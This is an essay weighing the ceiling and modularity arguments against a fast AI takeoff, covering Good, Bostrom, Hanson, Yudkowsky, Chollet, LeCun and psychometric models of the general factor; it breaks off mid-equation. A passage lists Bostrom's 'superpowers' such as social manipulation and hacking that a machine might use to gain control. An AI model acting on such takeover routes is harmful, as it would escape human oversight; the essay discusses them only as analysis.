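# Upper limits to intelligence and the modularity of mind as arguments against fast takeoff

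## Fast takeoff and the two arguments against it

A fast takeoff is a hypothetical event in which an artificial intelligence goes from about human ability to far beyond it within minutes, hours or days. Writers who expect one usually expect it to come from an intelligence explosion, a feedback process in which AI improves AI and each improvement makes the next one faster or larger. The speed matters because a takeoff lasting decades would give governments time to pass laws, try them out and repeal the bad ones, while in an afternoon they could only use measures prepared beforehand.

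Some of the many objections to fast takeoff concern the outside world, where running experiments and building factories take time however intelligent the system is. Two others concern intelligence itself. According to the ceiling argument, no system can exceed a certain level of ability, and humans are already fairly close to it. According to the modularity argument, a mind consists of many separate parts, with no single part that an engineer could improve to raise every ability at once. The modularity argument gives no reason to think that superhuman AI will never exist, though people often confuse the two arguments and often take both to support that conclusion.

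### Good's argument

The reasoning behind the intelligence explosion is short and just over sixty years old. The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, put it into a few sentences, which come apart into four steps:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far outdo the cleverest human in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
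3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than humans can, including machines better than itself.
4. Those machines would be better designers again, and the process repeats.

Human intelligence then falls far behind, and the first such machine is the last invention people need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to control it.

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) filled a small gap in Good's argument that the machine can design something better than itself. A machine that is better than humans at design can design something more intelligent than the most intelligent machine humans could design. Humans designed this machine, so it can design something more intelligent than itself, and the same reasoning applies to its successor.

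Good also thought that the gap between an ordinary human mind and an ultraintelligent one was small. He wrote that a machine with only human abilities would be uneconomical, but that if somebody could build one, a machine costing twice as much would be fairly likely to be ultraintelligent. He gave no calculation for the factor of two.

The case for fast takeoff depends mainly on the assumptions that a better machine is possible at each step and that a more intelligent machine is sufficiently better at designing machines. According to the ceiling argument, a better machine is not always possible, because intelligence has an upper limit. The modularity argument is a reason to doubt the second assumption, since a machine that improves in one respect may be no better at the many other things that designing a mind involves.

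None of the four steps specifies a timescale. Chalmers defines superintelligence as at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He allows decades for AI to go from human level to smarter than any human, then decades more to reach superintelligence. He thinks "within years" would not be unreasonable either, but the argument doesn't depend on it.

A short timescale requires something more, and one candidate is what Chalmers calls a speed explosion. He traces the idea to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of machine intelligence. Suppose that designers double the speed of computers with every two years of work, and that the designers are themselves programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, then six months, then three, and the entire infinite series takes four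 years. Physical limits would end the series at some point. Chalmers also stresses that a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion are logically independent, so either could happen without the other.

### How fast, and what sets the speed

Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, starts the clock when a machine roughly matches one representative adult who has the usual tools and information to hand. He stops it at "strong superintelligence", a level vastly above the combined abilities of all humanity. That is a very long way, much longer than the distance from an average programmer to an excellent one. A slow takeoff covers it in decades or centuries, a moderate one in months or years, and a fast one in minutes, hours or days. (In the next chapter he lets weeks count as fast too.)

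What sets the speed, on his account, is a ratio:

$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimisation power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimisation power is the design effort going into the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. When it is high, a lot of effort produces only a small gain. The effort comes from the project that builds the system, from the rest of the world and, increasingly, from the system itself. Bostrom uses the term "crossover" for the point at which the system contributes more than all outside effort combined. Past that point, every gain in ability adds to the effort behind the next gain, and if recalcitrance stays constant, the system's ability grows exponentially.

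The ratio helps locate disagreements, but it proves nothing by itself. *Superintelligence 6*, a guide to the chapter for an online reading group, lists it as true by definition, and Bostrom concedes that it is only qualitative until somebody says how to measure its quantities. Both arguments against fast takeoff are claims about recalcitrance. If there is a ceiling on intelligence, recalcitrance becomes infinite when the system reaches it. If a mind is a large collection of separate parts, recalcitrance is high at every level of intelligence, because the effort has to be spread over all of them. Neither claim settles whether takeoff would be fast until somebody compares recalcitrance with the effort applied, which is the ratio's numerator. Improvement can speed up even as it gets steadily harder, if the effort grows faster than the difficulty.

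Bostrom suspects that recalcitrance might even fall around human level. He imagines a machine that understands text as well as a ten-year-old but reads at computer speed, so that it absorbs the Library of Congress within a few weeks. A project could also buy more computers and run more copies of the program.

The discussion under *Superintelligence 6* includes the objection that a machine that reads this fast would presumably have read most of the internet before reaching human level. Similarly, a team that could gain by buying more computers would probably have done so already. This is a good objection, and developers of large language models do work in that order, starting with the mass of text. It removes one source of a sudden jump but does not affect the crossover.

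Bostrom thinks a fast or moderate takeoff seems more likely than a slow one, though he does not rule out a slow one. Since a moderate takeoff can last years, a reader could agree with him and still reject a fast takeoff.

### Hanson's narrower target

The economist Robin Hanson has argued against Yudkowsky on this subject since 2008. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) published the dispute as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* ("foom" is slang for a very rapid takeoff). Hanson later repeated the objection in a review of Bostrom's book.

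Hanson argues against what he calls a local explosion, a fast takeoff inside a single project that starts with a tiny share of the world's resources. He finds it hard to believe that one machine could go within weeks from usually losing to a single human with ordinary tools to being able to take over the world. He denies that one small team could pull so far ahead of everybody else, because he thinks a capable mind has too many good parts for one team to improve them all. He does find it plausible that machines will eventually do nearly all mental tasks better than people, and he allows that smarter machines may greatly speed up economic growth.

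So a person can reject a local explosion and still expect very rapid growth shared by many firms and countries. A person can also reject every kind of fast takeoff and still expect superhuman AI to arrive over decades. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, a 2018 essay, holds the second view. It dismisses a takeoff in days as absurd but agrees that superhuman AI is quite likely to come, even if it takes a century.

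### What "more intelligent" can mean

Both arguments are of little use without a definition of greater intelligence. A machine could be more intelligent than a person by being faster, by doing a given task better, or by doing kinds of tasks the person cannot.

Speed is the easiest of these to picture. Bostrom describes a computer emulation of a human brain that runs ten thousand times faster. It reads a book in seconds and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, but the thesis need not contain anything beyond a human student's ability. Doing a given task better is also familiar, since chess programs already beat every human player. New kinds of ability are harder to imagine. Bostrom introduces them with the example of people with congenital amusia, who cannot recognise simple tunes but are normal in most other respects. If a brain can lack the circuitry for melody and otherwise work well,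 there may be talents for which no human brain has the circuitry, and we would find it hard to notice that we lacked them.

The distinction matters most for the ceiling argument. Nobody can play noughts and crosses better than perfectly, but a machine can play a million perfect games while a person plays one. This sort of limit applies to the quality of answers, not to how fast they are produced. It also doesn't limit numbers. A laboratory that runs a million copies of a human-level researcher gets far more research done without any one copy exceeding a human. Chalmers does not count a mere gain in speed as a gain in intelligence, but Bostrom counts both speed and numbers as routes to superintelligence. On Bostrom's usage, a proof that no mind could reason much better than a good human scientist would not rule out fast takeoff.

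### The ceiling argument

Written out, the argument runs:

1. There is a maximum level of intelligence.
2. The maximum lies not far above human level.
3. So growth must flatten before the gap between machines and humans becomes large.

It is easy to accept that intelligence has some upper limit. Bostrom expects his growth curves to fail as a system nears the physical limits to information processing, and Chalmers agrees that the laws of physics rule out endless improvement. But Chalmers also thinks the human brain is unlikely to be anywhere near those limits. If he is right, a machine could quickly go far past human ability before any limit slowed it down. The argument from upper limits therefore depends on the amount of headroom, which is the distance between the best human performance and the limit.

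Bostrom, following Yudkowsky, holds that there is enormous room for intelligence above the human level. He says the gap between a dull person and Einstein looks wide to people but would look tiny on a scale running from mice to possible machines. Nobody has built such a scale, so this is more an illustration than a finding. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* adds that a short distance on the scale would not show how long it takes to cross. One reader replied that distance and time should at least correlate, which seems fair, but a correlation would not show that the crossing takes days rather than decades.

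Mathematical definitions of intelligence, and proofs about what no algorithm can do, bear on the premise that intelligence has a maximum. Evidence about how near that maximum is comes from the physics of computation, the constraints on brains, the information available to any predictor, and the record of tasks in which machines have already passed people. Growth models bear on the argument's conclusion, because they give the point at which a ceiling begins to slow growth. All of this assumes that there is such a thing as intelligence and that some systems can have more of it than others, an assumption Chalmers makes openly for the sake of argument.

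If the upper limit to intelligence is close to the human level, no machine will ever get far beyond humans, quickly or slowly. That is a much stronger conclusion than "no fast takeoff", and Hanson does not hold it.

Some people who invoke a ceiling mean only diminishing returns, where each further unit of effort or computing power brings a smaller gain. If every tenfold increase in computing power adds ten points to a system's score, the score can rise without limit, but each ten points takes ten times as much computing power as the ten before. A ceiling is like the maximum mark on an exam. A candidate who already scores 97 out of 100 can gain only three more marks, however much they study. An observer who sees only that progress is slowing often cannot tell whether the cause is a ceiling or diminishing returns. Either could prevent a fast takeoff, but only a ceiling limits how capable machines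 can eventually become.

Returns also don't have to diminish steadily. Bostrom gives the counterexample of a jigsaw puzzle, where the corners and edges go in easily, the middle is slow, and the work then speeds up again because so few pieces remain.

### The modularity argument

The other argument has this form:

1. Ability across many kinds of task comes from many distinct parts.
2. Engineers must improve each part separately.
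3. So the whole cannot improve suddenly.

A module is a part that does one kind of job largely on its own. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* adds that improving the parts does not automatically improve the whole, because the parts also have to work together. No part must dominate the others or hold up the flow of information, and finding an arrangement that works takes a good deal of trial and error.

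Bostrom accepts that minds have parts but draws nearly the opposite conclusion about takeoff. Without the modules for complex language, he suggests, *Homo sapiens* might have been just another ape, and one new set of modules of comparable value would make us superintelligent. If some parts matter that much, a designer need not improve all of them. He also describes an AI with one subsystem of specialised tricks and another for general reasoning. While the general reasoner is the weaker of the two, it contributes nothing, so its progress does not show. Once it overtakes the tricks, the whole system starts to improve at the reasoner's pace. The *Critique* replies that this assumes what it should prove, since the system improves fast only if the reasoner was already improving fast. That seems right about the speed, but the example still shows that the rate of progress can change abruptly in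 a system with separate parts.

Even if a mind has many parts that must be improved separately, takeoff could still be fast. A small team would need many years to improve a thousand parts, but after the crossover, a thousand copies of a capable program might work on them all at once. A defender of the modularity argument therefore has to show that the work can't be done in parallel, or that some stage, such as testing the parts together, would stay slow no matter how many copies worked on it.

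Brain injuries that destroy one ability and spare the rest are evidence about whether the mind has separate parts. Correlations between abilities help show whether those parts must be improved separately. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and if AI models show the same pattern, something in training may be improving many abilities together. Closing the gap in the argument's last step requires evidence about bottlenecks, the stages of a process that limit the whole no matter how much the other stages improve.

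The ceiling argument and the modularity argument are hard to combine, because a ceiling on intelligence makes most sense if intelligence is a single quantity, while the modularity argument is strongest if intelligence is many separate abilities. Someone who makes both arguments has to claim that each ability has its own ceiling and that all these ceilings are low. Arithmetic is already an exception, since a pocket calculator is far better at it than any person.

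## Is intelligence one quantity?

Bostrom's scale from mice to machines requires that minds can be ranked by intelligence, and Good's argument seems to require this too, since each machine in his series has to be more intelligent than the last. Several critics deny that such a scale exists. If they are right, it is unclear what a ceiling on intelligence would limit, or what would increase in an intelligence explosion.

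### The trouble with a single score

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that there is no non-arbitrary way to measure intelligence as a single number. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and an animal or a program may do well with some and badly with others. Producing a single number requires choosing which kinds of task to include, deciding how much each counts, measuring performance and combining the results. If one method gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, an equally plausible method will give it a very different figure.

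Which of two systems counts as more intelligent can depend on how much weight each ability gets. Suppose system A scores 90 in mathematics and 30 in negotiation, while system B scores 60 and 70. If mathematics counts three times as much as negotiation, A averages 75 and B averages 62.5. If the weights are reversed, A averages 45 and B averages 67.5. We can't determine which weights are correct by examining A or B.

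Chilson and Schwitzgebel apply this to takeoff. A graph of exponentially growing intelligence plots intelligence against time, and without an ordering of minds there is nothing to plot against time. Even an ordering isn't enough, because it gives only ranks. If we know only that each machine in a series is more intelligent than the one before, we can label the machines 1, 2, 3, 4 or 1, 2, 4, 8, and only the second set of labels looks exponential. Calling the growth exponential requires a scale on which the size of a step is meaningful, and nobody has one for intelligence in general.

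But the argument is weaker against rough comparisons. If we add a system C that scores 20 in both subjects, every weighting puts it last, because weights can change the order of two systems only when each is better at something. Real cases are seldom that clear, since even a squirrel can beat a person at finding buried acorns, but the squirrel ranks higher overall only if that skill gets nearly all the weight. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves say that chess programs and self-driving cars are narrower than people on almost any plausible measure. Fast takeoff is a claim about very unequal minds, so it may need only a rough ranking. Chilson and Schwitzgebel do expect AI systems to go on combining superhuman strengths with surprising weaknesses, but that forecast doesn't follow from their definition.

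The technology writer Kevin Kelly goes further, calling "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on his site The Technium. He challenges anyone to rank eight animals by intelligence, including an octopus, a squirrel, a parrot and a blue whale. He also says that engineers always face trade-offs, so a mind that does everything can't do each thing as well as a specialist. After two centuries of industry, no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. He therefore expects AI to produce many new kinds of mind, but none that does everything better than we do.

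The trade-off is real if the budget is fixed. A builder with one engine has to choose between a fast lorry and a strong one, but a bigger engine can make the lorry both faster and stronger. Similarly, a much larger system could beat a smaller one at everything, even if specialists of its own size would beat it at each task. The industrial comparison is better evidence, but a takeoff could come from a project with a thousand specialised programs instead of one machine.

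Kelly also says that AI ability is not growing exponentially by any measure, which is in tension with his claim that there is no single thing to measure. When he asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil about the lack of exponential growth, Kurzweil replied that each new level of ability takes an exponential improvement in computation and algorithms, so the levels arrive at a steady pace. Kurzweil is describing diminishing returns, which would be a problem for fast takeoff whether or not intelligence is one quantity.

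### Hanson's theory of betterness

Hanson made a satirical version of the complaint in *The Betterness Explosion*, a 2011 post on his blog Overcoming Bias. In it, somebody discovers a grand theory of betterness and uses it to improve her health, her wealth, her work habits and the theory itself. After a few rounds she is so much better at everything that she can conquer the world, and everyone else has to hope she is nice. Hanson thinks this is silly because "better" is a word about what we want, and there is no reason to expect one discovery to cover everything we want. He says "intelligent" works in much the same way. An intelligent thing has many useful capabilities, and making it broadly smarter means improving a wide range of them, usually with no quick way to do it.

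Hanson allows one exception, the removal of an artificial restriction. If a drug has left a person barely able to think, stopping the drug improves many abilities at once.

A commenter under the Overcoming Bias post objected that the comparison is unfair, because nobody expects a better cup of tea and a better car to share a mechanism, but the abilities of one mind might share some. Hanson answered that a comprehensive theory of intelligence is pretty much a comprehensive theory of betterness, and that such theories can exist but are unlikely to add great power. The commenter's argument is stronger, because Hanson's analogy assumes that mental abilities don't share a mechanism, which is the point in dispute. The drug example also counts against Hanson a little, because it shows that some single causes affect many abilities. He could reply that it is easier to break a mind with one change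 than to improve it, and that is certainly true of most machines.

Another commenter argued that engineers wouldn't need a theory of intelligence to improve a mind in software. They could add neurons, test whether the program runs mazes better, and keep the changes that work.

### Intelligence as something like strength

Scott Alexander argues in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) that the word "intelligence" is no more problematic than most words. Saying that Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother means that he would beat her at lifting weights, boxing, wrestling and gripping things. It doesn't require some essence of strength, and because these abilities tend to go together, using one word for them saves time. There may be no answer to whether Tyson is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger, since one might box better and the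 other lift more. Likewise, Einstein was more intelligent than a toddler, but it may be pointless to ask whether he was more intelligent than Beethoven.

On this account, a concept is a bundle of correlations and would be useless without them. People's scores on different mental tests do correlate, in Alexander's example about as strongly as the grip strength of one hand correlates with that of the other. This is compatible with most of what Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue. Alexander doesn't claim a precise scale, and they say that a single number loses a lot of information to the extent that correlations are weak. They disagree mostly about how strong the correlations are, particularly outside our species.

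Alexander also gives a reason to expect many abilities to improve together in AI. The "bitter lesson" of his title is the computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that adding computing power and training data tends to beat building human expertise into a program. For years, he says, researchers mocked the idea of intelligence as a substance that one could add more of. Then OpenAI trained very large networks on very large amounts of text, and each model was better than the last at a wide range of tasks. If that is right, engineers can raise many abilities together by making the network bigger and training it on more data, without the grand theory that Hanson doubted.

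Alexander imagines a box of steroids with a very tight lid to show that an intelligence explosion is at least a coherent idea. Only a strong person can open the box, and whoever does can take the steroids and become stronger. He thinks people have already done something similar with their minds. They became clever enough to invent writing, which let them teach each other and become cleverer in practice, and later they discovered that iodine supplements raise a population's IQ by a few points.

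The box in Alexander's example gives only one boost in strength. An explosion would need a series of boxes, each with a tighter lid and a stronger drug, and each drug would have to give enough strength to open the next box. Opening a lid also takes only strong hands and arms, so somebody with feeble legs could open the first box, and could go on to open tighter ones as long as the drug strengthened the hands and arms. Alexander claims only that an explosion is a coherent idea, not that one will happen, and his example supports only that claim.

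### Chollet and the no free lunch theorem

In his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", the AI researcher François Chollet says there is no such thing as general intelligence. He cites the "no free lunch" theorem, that "no problem-solving algorithm can outperform random chance across all possible problems." Yudkowsky quotes both points and answers the essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

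David Wolpert and William Macready proved the best-known version of the theorem in 1997, for search problems. Take a finite set of possible answers and a problem that gives each answer a score. A search algorithm tries answers one at a time, never repeating one, and may use the scores so far to choose what to try next. For any two algorithms $a_1$ and $a_2$,

$$\sum_f P(d_m \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_f P(d_m \mid f, m, a_2)$$

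Here $f$ is one way of assigning scores to answers, $m$ is the number of answers tried and $d_m$ is the list of scores found. The sum counts every possible assignment equally. Averaged this way, every search algorithm does exactly as well as a random search. Chollet's sentence is correct if "across" means "on average across". An algorithm can beat chance on many problems, but it must then do worse than chance on others.

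Prediction works the same way. Three coin flips, for example, can produce eight possible sequences. Someone who always predicts that the next flip will repeat the last one makes two predictions per sequence, sixteen in all, and gets eight right. Someone who always predicts a change also gets eight right. After any beginning, as many sequences continue with heads as with tails, so earlier flips don't help predict later ones.

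The result therefore depends on counting every sequence equally, but in our world some sequences are more likely than others. As Yudkowsky points out, someone who gave every sequence equal weight would see a thousand heads in a row and still put the chance of another at one half. Suppose instead that every coin has two heads or two tails, so that only HHH and TTT occur. The person who predicts repetition then beats the person who predicts change every time.

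Yudkowsky's own example is a rule of Laplace's for predicting a coin that may be biased. After $M$ heads and $N$ tails, the rule gives the chance of heads on the next flip as

$$\frac{M+1}{M+N+2}$$

Laplace's rule puts the probability of heads at one half before any flips, and at five sixths after four heads and no tails. If the coin lands heads 73% of the time, a fixed rule that always gives 0.73 is perfect from the start, and Laplace's rule needs a couple of hundred flips to get about as close. If the coin lands heads 7% of the time, Laplace's rule adjusts to this, while the fixed rule keeps predicting heads and is wrong 93 times in 100. On a fair coin, Laplace's rule soon settles near one half and loses very little.

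One predictor can be meaningfully more general than another if it does well in more of the worlds we might be in. People are more general than Laplace's rule because they notice that HTTHTTHTT repeats, while the rule only converges on a one-third chance of heads. Yudkowsky claims only an informal ordering between large milestones like these, about as much as Alexander claims for strength.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was harsher. Yudkowsky quotes him as calling the no free lunch theorem trivial and saying that citing it to claim anything useful about the limits of AI "is not a promising sign." That seems fair. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a forum post, also treats the theorem as uninteresting, since nobody needs a mind that succeeds in every environment, only in most. It then raises the more serious possibility that some stronger result might be true, which would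 make it very hard to get intelligence to generalise even in an orderly world like ours. The no free lunch theorem doesn't settle whether such a result holds.

Chollet also argues that humans are specialised in being human, as octopuses are in being octopuses, and that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. Yudkowsky answers that the human speciality is broad enough to have taken people to the Moon, and that people can learn to fly aeroplanes even though evolution did nothing to prepare them for it. Chollet adds that a mind needs a body, an upbringing and an environment, so improving the brain alone won't help much. Yudkowsky agrees that any mind needs some experience but asks why it should need a lot. His example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that in three days went from knowing only the rules of Go to playing far better than any human. This is weaker evidence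 than he makes it sound, because a Go program can play millions of games against itself and get a clear result from each one immediately, and few problems outside games are like that.

In his best-known argument, Chollet says that if intelligence alone determined what a mind can do, people with extraordinary IQs would have extraordinary power over the world, and mostly they don't. Yudkowsky replies that no genius ever had a brain a hundred times larger than normal or ten thousand times faster. The cleverest chimpanzees don't build rockets, but that doesn't show that humans can't. Comparing people shows the effects of small differences in a shared design, and a takeoff would involve much larger differences.

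### LeCun and Hassabis

The same dispute resurfaced in December 2025 between two of the best-known people in AI. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, appeared on The Information Bottleneck's *EP20* (2025), a podcast episode about why he thinks large language models will never lead to human-level AI. *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, an article in The Decoder, quotes him as saying that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He argues that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. His example was chess, which he thinks people play terribly because they don't have the memory to search through many possible moves.

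Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree in what it learns. But he said that brains and large AI models are approximate Turing machines, so with enough time, memory and data they could learn anything a computer can compute. He also found it amazing that people had invented chess at all, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

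Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including LeCun, then argued his side at length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They say that even Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards. Even if brains are approximate Turing machines, which they doubt, a real brain has limited time and memory and can represent only an infinitesimal fraction of all possible functions.

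Both of these general points are weak. An old home computer with unlimited memory is also a Turing machine, so being one doesn't distinguish intelligent systems from others. Almost all possible functions are patternless tables of numbers that nobody would want to compute, so being unable to represent them is not a serious weakness. Like the no free lunch argument, this second point treats every function as equally important.

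Goldfeder and colleagues cite the theorem to argue that truly general AI is infeasible, and they add that a system spreading finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none left for each. The energy argument doesn't depend on the theorem, and it works only if the tasks have little in common. They grant that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share a structure, though it can do harm when the tasks conflict. Alexander and Hanson disagree about how much the useful tasks have in common, which is an empirical question.

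The paper proposes replacing general intelligence with a measure of how quickly a system learns new skills, including useful skills that no human has. Learning speed is sensible to measure, but the weighting problem remains. A system might learn languages quickly and surgery slowly, and somebody has to decide how much each counts. The paper limits the tasks to those with "utility" and leaves others to define it.

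Much of the disagreement is about the word "general". Hassabis's position didn't commit him to the view that current machines had general intelligence. In January 2026 he called them "nowhere near" human-level general intelligence, according to Fortune (2026). LeCun, in another report by The Decoder, says that real intelligence shows when you solve new problems without prior training. An ability to deal with any new problem sounds rather like what other people mean by general intelligence.

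### Whether an explosion needs a scale

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a 2018 forum essay that precedes the one on fast takeoff, argues that Bostrom's case for the feedback loop switches between two meanings of "intelligence". When he says that a superintelligent machine would be better than people at building AI, he uses the word to mean the ability to do all the mental tasks humans can do, including building AI. But when he says that the machine's intelligence would then grow exponentially, he treats intelligence as one number that drives its own growth. The broad meaning may not provide a single variable for his growth equation, and a machine could score high on the narrow one and still be useless at building AI.

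This seems right as a criticism of Bostrom's wording. But the loop still works if we replace "intelligence" with "the ability to design AI", and the machines then don't need unrelated abilities such as writing poetry. Hanson rejects the scenario but describes its starting point in the same way. In a passage reproduced in Muehlhauser (2016), *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, he describes the explosion as beginning soon after an AI can usefully modify its own mental architecture. Chollet, in AI Podcast Clips' *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*, also introduces the idea in terms of one problem, building such an AI, which the AI might solve better than people can.

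Yudkowsky's later work moves away from a scale as well. According to *New report*, which announces his long paper on the economics of an intelligence explosion, the key issue is what returns a system gets from investing in thinking, and whether it can reinvest them to become smarter still. Progress in AI design also has natural units, such as the time it takes to halve the computing power needed for a given result. These units can serve as the graph's missing axis, at least for this one ability.

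Designing AI is of course several abilities. It involves programming, inventing methods, choosing experiments and judging the results, and the *Critique* expects each to need improvement in the right balance with the others. A reader replied that the single quantity is a red herring, because an AI could improve several variables at once. The mathematics supports the reader. Let $x$ be skill at programming and $y$ skill at choosing experiments, and suppose that each improves at a rate proportional to the other:

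$$\frac{dx}{dt} = ky, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = kx$$

Adding the two equations shows that $x + y$ grows at the rate $k(x+y)$, so the sum grows exponentially even though neither variable is "intelligence" and neither directly increases its own growth rate. The equations don't show that real abilities help each other this way. If the work also required a third skill that nothing improved, that skill could limit the growth of the other two.

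If a system does become much better at designing AI but stays poor at negotiation, laboratory work and handling objects, it could try to build a successor without those weaknesses. To build a better negotiator, it would need examples to learn from and a way to tell good negotiators from bad ones. Judging a successor doesn't always require matching its ability, since a weak chess player can find out which of two programs is better by letting them play each other. A commenter on Overcoming Bias therefore overstated the problem in arguing that self-improvement of any kind is impossible because a mind can't judge a mind better than itself. But where no such contest exists, or the result takes years to arrive, a weakness could last a long time.

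How much a lasting weakness matters depends on what it is. Being bad at poetry wouldn't slow an AI's self-improvement, but if better AI required new chip factories and the system couldn't build them, it would have to wait for people. Such a system would also fall short of superintelligence as Bostrom defines it, which requires beating humans in virtually all domains. He lists six "superpowers" that a machine might use to gain control: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and economic productivity. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* correctly argues that having one of these doesn't guarantee the rest. If skill at AI design turned out to be very narrow, an explosion in that skill could leave other abilities almost unchanged.

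The case for specialisation doesn't make an intelligence explosion less likely, though people often use it that way. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that a system trained only to fold proteins will do it better than one that also has to fold laundry. By the same reasoning, a system trained only to design AI should be better at it than a generalist of the same size. It could surpass human designers while still being bad at most other things, so its average score across many tasks might look unimpressive. Chilson and Schwitzgebel report a similar warning from the philosopher Susan Schneider that people who expect AI to become humanlike before it becomes superintelligent may be caught off guard.

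## Why abilities rise together in people and in AI models

Whether a machine that got better at designing AI would also get better at other things depends on how abilities are connected. Psychologists have collected evidence about this in people for more than a century, and since 2023 researchers have applied the same statistical methods to AI models. People who score well on one test tend to score well on others, and so do models. A mind made of a thousand independent parts would produce the same correlations, so they don't establish that there is a single component an engineer could improve to raise every ability.

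### The general factor in people

In 1904, the English psychologist Charles Spearman described the tendency of people's mental abilities to rise together, which psychologists call the positive manifold. *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g* counts it among the most replicated findings in psychology. But according to *g versus c*, tables of correlations from IQ tests often include some low, zero and even negative values.

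Spearman supposed that every test score has two ingredients, a general one that all the tests share and another that matters only for that test:

$$x_i = \lambda_i g + s_i$$

Here $x_i$ is a person's score on test $i$, $g$ is their general ability and $s_i$ is the specific ingredient. The loading $\lambda_i$ is how strongly the test depends on $g$. If the scores and $g$ all have a standard deviation of 1, and the specific ingredients are uncorrelated with $g$ and each other, then the correlation between tests $i$ and $k$ is $\lambda_i \lambda_k$. A vocabulary test with a loading of 0.8 and a puzzle test with a loading of 0.6 would have a correlation of 0.48.

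Statisticians extract the general factor by finding the loadings that best reproduce the correlations between tests. The square of a test's loading is the share of the variance in its scores that $g$ accounts for, which is 64% for vocabulary and 36% for puzzles in this example. For intelligence tests as a whole, *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* gives a typical figure of 40–60%.

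Principal component analysis, a closely related method, finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of the variance as possible. If ten tests all correlate with each other at 0.3, this sum, called the first component, captures 37% of the variance, and if they correlate at 0.5, it captures 55%. A large first component is mostly another way of reporting high correlations, so it gives no further evidence about their cause.

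Spearman thought abilities rise together because of a sort of mental energy, and others have suggested mental speed. Later researchers added group factors such as verbal and spatial ability between the tests and $g$, because a single factor didn't describe the correlations well enough. If one resource lies behind $g$, increasing it should improve nearly everything a person does with their mind, which would seriously weaken the modularity argument, at least for minds like ours.

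### Thomson's thousand parts

In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that the correlations don't require such a resource. In his model, a mind has $N$ small parts, which he called bonds, and they vary independently from one person to the next. Each test draws on a random selection of bonds. According to *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable*, every bond has the same chance of being selected.

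Let each part have a standard deviation of 1, and let a test score be the sum of the parts that the test uses. Test A uses a share $p$ of the parts and test B a share $q$. The variances of independent quantities add up, so the scores have variances $pN$ and $qN$. The two scores vary together only because of the parts they have in common. Since each test selects at random, they have $pqN$ parts in common on average, and this is also their expected covariance. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives the expected correlation:

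$$\frac{pqN}{\sqrt{pN}\,\sqrt{qN}} = \sqrt{pq}$$

With 1,000 parts and 300 per test, two tests share about 90 parts and correlate at 90/300, or 0.3.

The result can also be written as $\sqrt{p}\times\sqrt{q}$, the product of one number for each test. Spearman's formula predicts this pattern, with $\sqrt{p}$ as the loading. So when there are many parts, we can't tell the two theories apart from the correlations alone. A statistician who analysed Thomson's imaginary people would find a general factor, and each test's loading would be its correlation with the sum of all 1,000 parts. In this model $g$ is only this sum, so it results from how well the parts work, whereas Spearman thought it caused people's test performance.

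If one part improves by one standard deviation, scores on each test that uses it rise by one point. Scores on such a test have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{300}$, about 17.3 points, so the gain is only about 0.06 standard deviations. Scores on the 70% of tests that don't use the part stay the same.

This supports a parenthetical remark in Hanson's Overcoming Bias review of Bostrom's book. He says that a common $g$ would appear even if the modules of the mind varied independently, because most mental tasks use many modules. He is right, so the existence of $g$ does not by itself refute his view of the mind.

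The same arithmetic supports Hanson's argument less if somebody can improve many parts at once. Improving 58 of the 1,000 parts by one standard deviation each raises the average test score by one standard deviation. Improving all of them by that amount raises every score by more than 17 standard deviations, far beyond any human who has ever lived. Such people don't exist because a person who is lucky with some parts is nearly always unlucky with others. The calculation assumes that the parts' contributions add up, and for improvements this large they probably wouldn't. Still, a mind with many small parts can have a lot of room for improvement.

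Thomson's parts are also not modules in the strictest sense. If verbal tests used only verbal parts and spatial tests used only spatial parts, the two kinds of test would share no parts and their scores would not correlate. The positive manifold therefore counts against a mind in which every ability has its own separate parts, unless something else, such as health or schooling, affects all of them.

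### Abilities that help or limit each other

Han van der Maas, a Dutch psychologist, proposed another explanation with his colleagues in 2006. In their model, abilities start out unrelated and come to correlate during childhood because each one helps the others to grow. A child with a good vocabulary, for example, gets more out of an arithmetic lesson. The equations come from ecology, where they describe species that benefit from each other's presence. With only two abilities, the levels at which they settle are

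$$x_1 = K_1 + m x_2, \qquad x_2 = K_2 + m x_1$$

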